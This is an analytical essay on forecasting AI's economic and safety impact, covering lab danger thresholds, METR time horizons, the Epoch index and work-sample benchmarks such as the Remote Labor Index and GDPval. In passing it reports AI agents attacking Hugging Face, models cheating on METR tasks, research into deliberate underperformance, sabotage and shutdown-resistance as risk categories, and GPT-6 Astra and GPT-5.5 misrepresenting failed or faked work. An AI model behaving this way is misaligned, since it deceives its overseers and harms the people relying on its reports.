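The wording of a threshold can change, though. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 in May to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas, the earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. That model might have met the old threshold but not the new one, so results from before and after May are not strictly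 comparable. OpenAI's definitions may change too. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework. In the breach, OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The companies themselves decide whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgment". Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests it will base the decision on. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of Anthropic's risk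 reports and has to approve the reviewers.

OpenAI relied partly on judgment when it classified its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this finding was preliminary and that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. A forecaster who waited for OpenAI's first public warning therefore had only 25 days' notice.

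ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that have since given METR and three other outside groups more access to OpenAI's internal models and safeguards. Their task is to examine whether the models behave as intended and whether monitoring works, while OpenAI still makes the decision about thresholds.

### Why passing a threshold does not measure harm

A model that passes a threshold has shown an ability under test conditions, but the test doesn't measure how much harm to expect from the model. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. This is sensible because attackers may find ways around refusals, but most users will have a more restricted version. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound because better tools may later improve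 the same model's performance. It is also studying whether models might deliberately perform badly in tests.

The same ability can lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose 100 groups want to make a biological weapon, each has a 1% chance of success, and unrestricted help from a model would raise this to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 3. If safeguards stop 95 of the groups from getting any help, it rises only to 1.1. If only one group wants to make a weapon, it rises from 0.01 to 0.03 even without safeguards. To estimate harm, a forecaster has to know the model's ability, but also how many people would try, how well the safeguards work and how much damage a successful attack would do.

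Kokotajlo himself pointed out in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. He meant that causing a catastrophe might be easier than accelerating growth. But his observation also implies that actors can have the ability to cause a catastrophe for years without using it. It is also uncertain whether a model's cyber abilities would help or harm security overall, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

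Anthropic's risk reports address part of this problem by considering abilities, safeguards and possible routes to harm together. This assessment is more relevant than a threshold, but it depends on more judgments that outsiders may dispute. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

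The frameworks also leave out some of the abilities in Kokotajlo's argument. One of his routes to a point of no return is AI persuasion that damages people's collective ability to reason about AI. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm and the company thought many of the risks required a society-wide response. The framework lists abilities closer to takeover, such as resisting shutdown, self-replication and undermining safeguards, but only as subjects for research, and sets no High or Critical levels for them.

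Anthropic has a threshold closer to loss of control. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act moderately autonomously and deceptively. The question is whether such AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. As with self-sufficiency, the answer depends on where people have deployed AI as well as what it can do.

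In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds that would not be tied to one kind of danger. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Developers would combine other tests with perplexity, a score based on how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. A general threshold might catch a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to list, but only if that ability rose along with the general score.

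## The view that one general score or trend is enough

Many forecasters assume that most of AI's abilities rise together, and OpenAI's general threshold relies on the same assumption. If they do, one well-measured trend would predict the rest, so a forecaster wouldn't need separate measures of coding, accounting and biology. The forecaster could also extend that trend years before AI automated any job.

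Most benchmarks are unsuitable for tracking long trends because each covers a narrow range of difficulty. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, so the scores are informative only for a short time in between. A scale that covers both weak and strong models gives a much longer record. The two best-known scales of this kind are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

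METR chose to measure the length of tasks partly because AI agents often seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with knowing how to do any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). The time a task took people also strongly predicted whether a model could do it. But METR said it was unclear how the trend in task length corresponded to real-world impact.

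### How METR measures time horizons

METR uses a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
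3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, going from 15 minutes to an hour is as big a step as going from one hour to four.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then even, then 1 to 4. Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four, so *b* is 1. The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If a model released eight months later has a 50% horizon of four hours, the horizon has doubled twice, which makes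 the doubling time four months.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The people METR times are new to the project, like freelancers. An employee who already knew the code might finish much sooner, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace four hours of an employee's day.

### Values and doubling times

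The first four estimates in the table come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). METR later corrected an error that had raised some recent values by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | about 0.5 to 2 hours |
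| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the year from which the trend is measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates imply growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

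Scores and trends also depend on which tasks are included. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. This made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Some of the rapid growth may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2024, so a trend that starts then probably makes later progress look easier than it is.

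Even so, extrapolating the long-run trend would have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what that trend implied. According to Planned Obsolescence, the best measured horizon at the time was about five hours, and Opus 4.6 raised it to about 12 within a few weeks.

### Why the measure has reached its ceiling

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at the top of the range in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

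Cheating makes the estimates more uncertain. In June, METR reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and did not consider any of them robust. Few tasks are long enough to test the top of the range, so a handful of disputed runs can change the estimate substantially.

METR has since added evaluations with much longer tasks and more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A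 trend based on easily checked tasks would miss both weaknesses.

### Objections to the time horizon

An employer would rarely accept work that failed half the time. Marcus makes this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that Mythos reached the ceiling only at 50% success, which leaves plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. In the worked example above, the 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

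METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If that continues, requiring higher reliability mainly moves the forecast date later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an early estimate of the model's horizons, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. With a doubling time of four months, the 80% horizon would take about 14 months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. But Opus 4.5 did no better at 80% than some older models, so the two horizons don't always rise together.

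AI can also be reliable on some tasks near its 50% horizon, which the horizon alone doesn't show. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The focus on software is harder to defend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for one kind of work is a thousandth of software's, it needs about ten doublings to reach software's current level, which would take more than three years at a four-month doubling time. Horizons could therefore grow at the same rate in every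 domain and still reach a useful level many years apart.

Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that they are scored automatically, that none involves working with other agents and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the sample of people METR timed was far too small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are unrealistic, and its follow-up work found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Time horizons also do not fit results on freelance projects.

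Data from inside AI companies suggests that the difference is large. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so the 50% horizon on this work was probably around three hours or less. Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a single average would be a poor guide to either.

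Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the 80% horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 to 41 times as long. He accepts that a gap of up to tenfold was predictable, because an expert can finish many tasks much faster than the people METR timed. His claim that the gap is widening is less certain. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as models improved, according to the Russian news site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they kept choosing harder tasks, success rates would understate progress.

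### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tries to avoid depending on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published results:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 155. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. At 165 it should score 99% and 88%. The easier benchmark is now nearly useless, but the harder one still shows the improvement. Because many models have been tested on both, Epoch can place the benchmarks on the same scale and compare models that were never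 tested on the same one.

GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 80% time horizon doubles about every 130 days at 14 points a year and about every 111 days at 16.4. Both are close to the four-month estimates, but the rule comes from models in METR's own sample, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

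The trend also depends on which models the index includes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on the company's internal index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in the public record came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

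The points have no direct economic meaning, because their calculation doesn't involve wages, output or the value of the work. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gain of 20 points means an improvement as large as the one between those two models. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that to say AI is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we would need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. He thinks no existing measure of AI capability works this way. The index can show that one model is better than another, but claims about acceleration also require assuming that its points are equal steps.

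### Defining AGI by profile or level

Other researchers have tried to measure how far AI is from human ability, which a trend line alone doesn't show. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, each weighted 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. That failure lowers the total by only 10 percentage points, but an assistant that forgets every previous day would be unable to do many jobs. The separate scores are therefore more useful to a forecaster than the total.

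*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) compares AI with skilled adults instead. A "Competent" AI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. A general AI has to reach the level on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT "Emerging", the level below Competent. These levels are easier to interpret than index points, but by design they don't measure whether anyone uses the AI.

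### From a trend to a forecast of impact

Forecasting from any of these measures requires stating the level at which transformation begins. Otherwise, an AI system can reach the maximum score on a test without anyone knowing what impact to expect.

For example, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Productivity statistics show no comparable change, so a forecaster can't infer economic impact from the rise in a score alone. This doesn't refute the idea that abilities rise together, because nobody had established what score would transform the economy.

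The level for the time horizon might be a month of skilled work if people or other AI systems could divide larger projects into month-long pieces. It might be a year or three years if AI had to carry out a whole research programme, in which each result changes what to do next. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so these levels refer to long tasks that can't easily be split up.

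Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of H hours then takes log₂(H/16) doublings. That is 3.4 doublings for a month of work (about 167 hours), 7.0 for a year and 8.6 for three years. The table gives the wait in months for different doubling times.

| Required horizon | 89-day doubling | Four-month doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
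| One month of work | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| One year of work | 20 | 28 | 45 |
| Three years of work | 25 | 34 | 55 |

With a four-month doubling time, transformation would begin in mid-2027 if it required a one-month horizon, in September 2028 if it required one year, and in March 2029 if it required three years. The choice of required horizon therefore changes the date by nearly two years on the same trend. The date also depends on the reliability required. Naam estimates that Mythos's horizon at 80% reliability is four hours, and starting there would add two doublings, or eight months, to every date. Starting from his estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI's real research would add about two years.

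## Does success on realistic work samples show that jobs can be automated?

The most direct way to find out whether AI can do a job is to give it some of the work and have a qualified person judge the result. Forecasters who track the share of jobs AI could do especially need such tests, because nobody has measured that share. Critics object that a job is more than a collection of tasks, and that the parts a tester can't supply as files may be the hardest.

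### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and kept 240 of the 550 projects they collected.

Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project is to make a 3D model and realistic pictures of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects were very large.

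Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but switched to asking for one overall judgment because a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

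Scale Labs' public *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard takes a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement between them. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because nearly every project failed when the test began. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

| AI system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
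|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported Fable 5's first published success rate, 16.1%. That rate covered only 218 of the 240 projects. It would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, but the model evidently passed about three of them. Fable 5 still leads the leaderboard, which has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

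With only 240 projects, chance also affects the result. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 would be about 12% to 21%. Even the low end is far above the result at launch.

Part of the rise came from better test conditions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the first models had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours and a computer with over 30 professional applications, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second AI agent also criticised each result, and the model revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out.

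However, Opus 4.8 passed only about half as many projects as Fable 5 under nearly the same conditions. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8, but the testers set both limits so that few projects would reach them. Most of the difference in results therefore probably comes from the models themselves.

Even an AI that can do some of the projects may not be worth trying. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. With a 15.8% chance of success on a $200 project, the client saves an average of $32, before paying for the AI and for the time spent checking its work. On a $633 project, the average saving is $100. If clients can't predict which projects AI will get right, a low success rate can make AI uneconomic even for projects it can do. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate the total cost of the projects if clients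 used AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply, but they leave out the cost of failed attempts.

### An unreliable judge and a missing time horizon

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to open both sets of files and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The testers adjusted the judge until its combined pass rate for four earlier AI systems matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. But it overstated the pass rates of two newer models. It passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the human evaluators' rate of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, more than twice their rate of 8.3%.

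For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom for one project, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Detecting this required inspecting the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still bad at operating. Even so, the AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did. A forecaster could use it to see which AI model is better, but not to estimate how much work AI can do.

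METR's time-horizon method assumes that AI succeeds less often on work that takes people longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, success stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased, so the Center for AI Safety could not fit a meaningful time horizon. The models failed at some work that is quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Time horizons are therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects AI will be able to do next, even if they predict progress on software.

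### GDPval and APEX-Agents

OpenAI designed GDPval to cover a much wider range of occupations. The company started with the nine industries that contribute most to US output and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim from the notes of two field investigators.

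Other experts compare the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%.

If two equally good workers tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of comparisons, so parity would be a combined score of 57% for wins and ties. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, which means the graders preferred its work to the professionals' fairly clearly. But the score shows little about the 26% of tasks on which its work was worse, which could include mistakes that an employer would find unacceptable.

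Later results are harder to interpret. OpenAI now uses an internal GDPval v2 with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, but this doesn't show how often it matched a professional. The analysis company Artificial Analysis runs another version. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on it, over 100 points above Fable 5. These are Elo points, as in chess, so a lead of 100 means winning about 64% of comparisons with the other model, and both models could still be worse than a person.

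APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, the AI has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The files for this task also include material about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

### Why scores of 4%, 74% and 30% coexisted

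In February 2026, a forecaster could therefore have said that AI could do 4%, 30% or 74% of realistic professional work, depending on which test they used. Brand and Burnham compared the designs of the three tests.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI |
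| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Needed files among many irrelevant ones |
| Judge | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | AI, against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

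AI models probably score low on the Remote Labor Index in large part because most of its projects involve producing images, sound or 3D objects, and models are generally weaker with these than with text. The index has so many such projects partly because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the results.

The software also made the projects harder. The testers ran the agents on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives. In another set-up, the agents relied on a separate video generator that had trouble drawing text accurately. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers provided more time and software, so poor conditions don't fully explain the low scores.

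Task length can't explain the order of the scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but its best score was well below GDPval's. One likely reason is that its tasks include irrelevant files, so the AI has to find the right material before using it. Another is that the task writers used AI models to help make the tasks harder, which lowers the score whether or not such tasks are common in a bank or law firm. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the 79 tools supplied to the agents hindered them, and that the agents would have done better writing their own code.

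Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. A useful experiment would hide the files needed for GDPval's tasks among thousands of others and measure how far the score falls. Until someone does this, none of the three percentages can serve as an estimate of how much professional work AI can do.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could do three pieces of his organisation's work well enough for him to accept, rather than building a standardised test. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each piece.

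| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's forecast of a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | It worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied survey data | So many small errors that Ho would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Copied the main text to one site, then invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

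The third task takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious copying, but two AI agents failed at it. On the second task, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would, and it fixed some problems but introduced others. A test that lets AI ask for help would be more realistic than GDPval, but this trial suggests that help alone would not have been enough.

In October, Epoch AI published a larger version of the experiment, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items.

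An average score of 65% doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that only a score of 100% would make a task fit to automate, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the AI's result on every task. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the difficulty has been overcome, because the AI may have met the easy items first.

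While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee's report with this error might earn a partial score for meeting most of the rubric and still mislead anyone who relied on its conclusion.

Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a leaderboard for 122 professional tasks, reports both the average score and the share of tasks a model fully passes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average score of 77.4%, but it fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The two measures can also rank models differently. One version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash averages 58.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.4%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol passes slightly more tasks. The average score may be a reasonable measure for AI used as an assistant, but the pass rate matters more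 for automation.

Epoch AI removed one task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. The organisation now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them understates progress, as does the count of open software requests. If an average of 65% covered 11 tasks, adding a twelfth with a perfect score would raise it to about 68%. The effect is small so far, but would grow if Epoch AI kept removing such tasks.

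A newer round tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. None met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The organisation is small and its work is unusual, so the results may not apply to an insurance company, for example. But its staff judge output that they would have to use themselves, which is rare in published tests.

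### What isolated tasks leave out

Employers also use work samples to assess human applicants, because someone who writes a good market report can usually do the rest of the job. This inference is much weaker for AI, as AI results on the bar exam showed.

Of the parts of a job that work samples leave out, gathering context is the one with the best evidence. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI starts with everything it needs, whereas an employee has to work out which colleague knows the answer, which spreadsheet is out of date and what the company agreed with the customer last year.

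SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released a test called GDPx in November 2026 that makes this part of the task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. In one, the AI has to navigate about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reported that the best model scored 12% at the test's release and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Months earlier, Opus 4.6 had scored 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers similar fields. The much larger collection of files might explain the difference, but GDPx's designers also chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and the tasks may simply be harder.

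In all three of the older tests, the AI also gets one set of instructions and submits one result. Clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft, and part of a designer's job is to find out. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with a client, such as tutoring and customer service. Transformer noted that models did worse on GDPval in many occupations that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants.

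Responsibility over months is the hardest thing to fit into a test. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake that nobody notices in one task out of 200. On a test with 240 tasks, it would make about one such mistake and score over 99%. But at four tasks a day, an employee does about 1,000 a year, so an AI doing the same job would make about five such mistakes a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm they do and whether anyone catches them in time. While Ho was testing the publishing task, the agent's cursor hovered over a button that would have sent garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching the agent, and as long as someone has to do that, the agent has not taken over responsibility for the work.

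The hardest part of a job can also shift, as with the accountant after AI took over the bookkeeping. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. If AI wrote better ones, Ho expects that the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions. He thinks such shifts can continue for a surprisingly long time, because people often discover a bottleneck only when they reach it. If so, a forecaster who equates a job with its present tasks will expect automation too soon.

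### The case that the scores still track usefulness

Despite these omissions, Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three tests to go along with real usefulness, though mainly as help with individual tasks. If AI got top scores on the tests, they think other professions would change much as programming has, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

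AI could remove jobs even if it never did a whole one. Suppose AI takes over 60% of the work in a department of ten, and checking its output takes 10% of the original hours. The remaining work, including the checking, is enough for five people. The department might cut five jobs, or it might keep all ten people and produce twice as much. A test of only whether AI could replace an employee would miss both effects.

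The objections are also weaker for freelance work than for employment. A freelancer sells finished projects, so an AI that can deliver the same project at an acceptable price can replace the freelancer without learning how the client's company works. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. This is consistent with AI replacing simple projects first, but the whole market also fell, so other causes could be involved. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI, so demand may be moving to those projects as well as shrinking.

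The omissions can also make AI look worse than it is. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. AI is comparatively good at software, but the index leaves out back-end development because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web browser. Its score could be too low for freelance work as a whole if enough of the missing work is like this, or too high if most of it involves clients. The index's makers think it is still highly representative, but Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page says there is not enough information to grade the benchmark.

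A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. If an AI has suitable software and enough time and still fails at a tidy, self-contained piece of work, it is unlikely to manage the job that contains it. But an AI can succeed at the sample and still be unable to do the job, which may depend on something the tester left out. Fable 5's 15.8% is good evidence that most of the sampled projects were beyond it in July 2026, but GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% did not show that three-quarters of the jobs in GDPval could be automated.

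### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could settle the disagreement by testing AI on work samples from a set of jobs and then having it do those jobs. They might choose 50 remote positions at random and draw 20 tasks from each for AI to attempt. An AI system would then take over each position for six months, with the accounts, inbox and colleagues a new employee would have. Researchers would compare its performance with that of newly hired people in matching positions.

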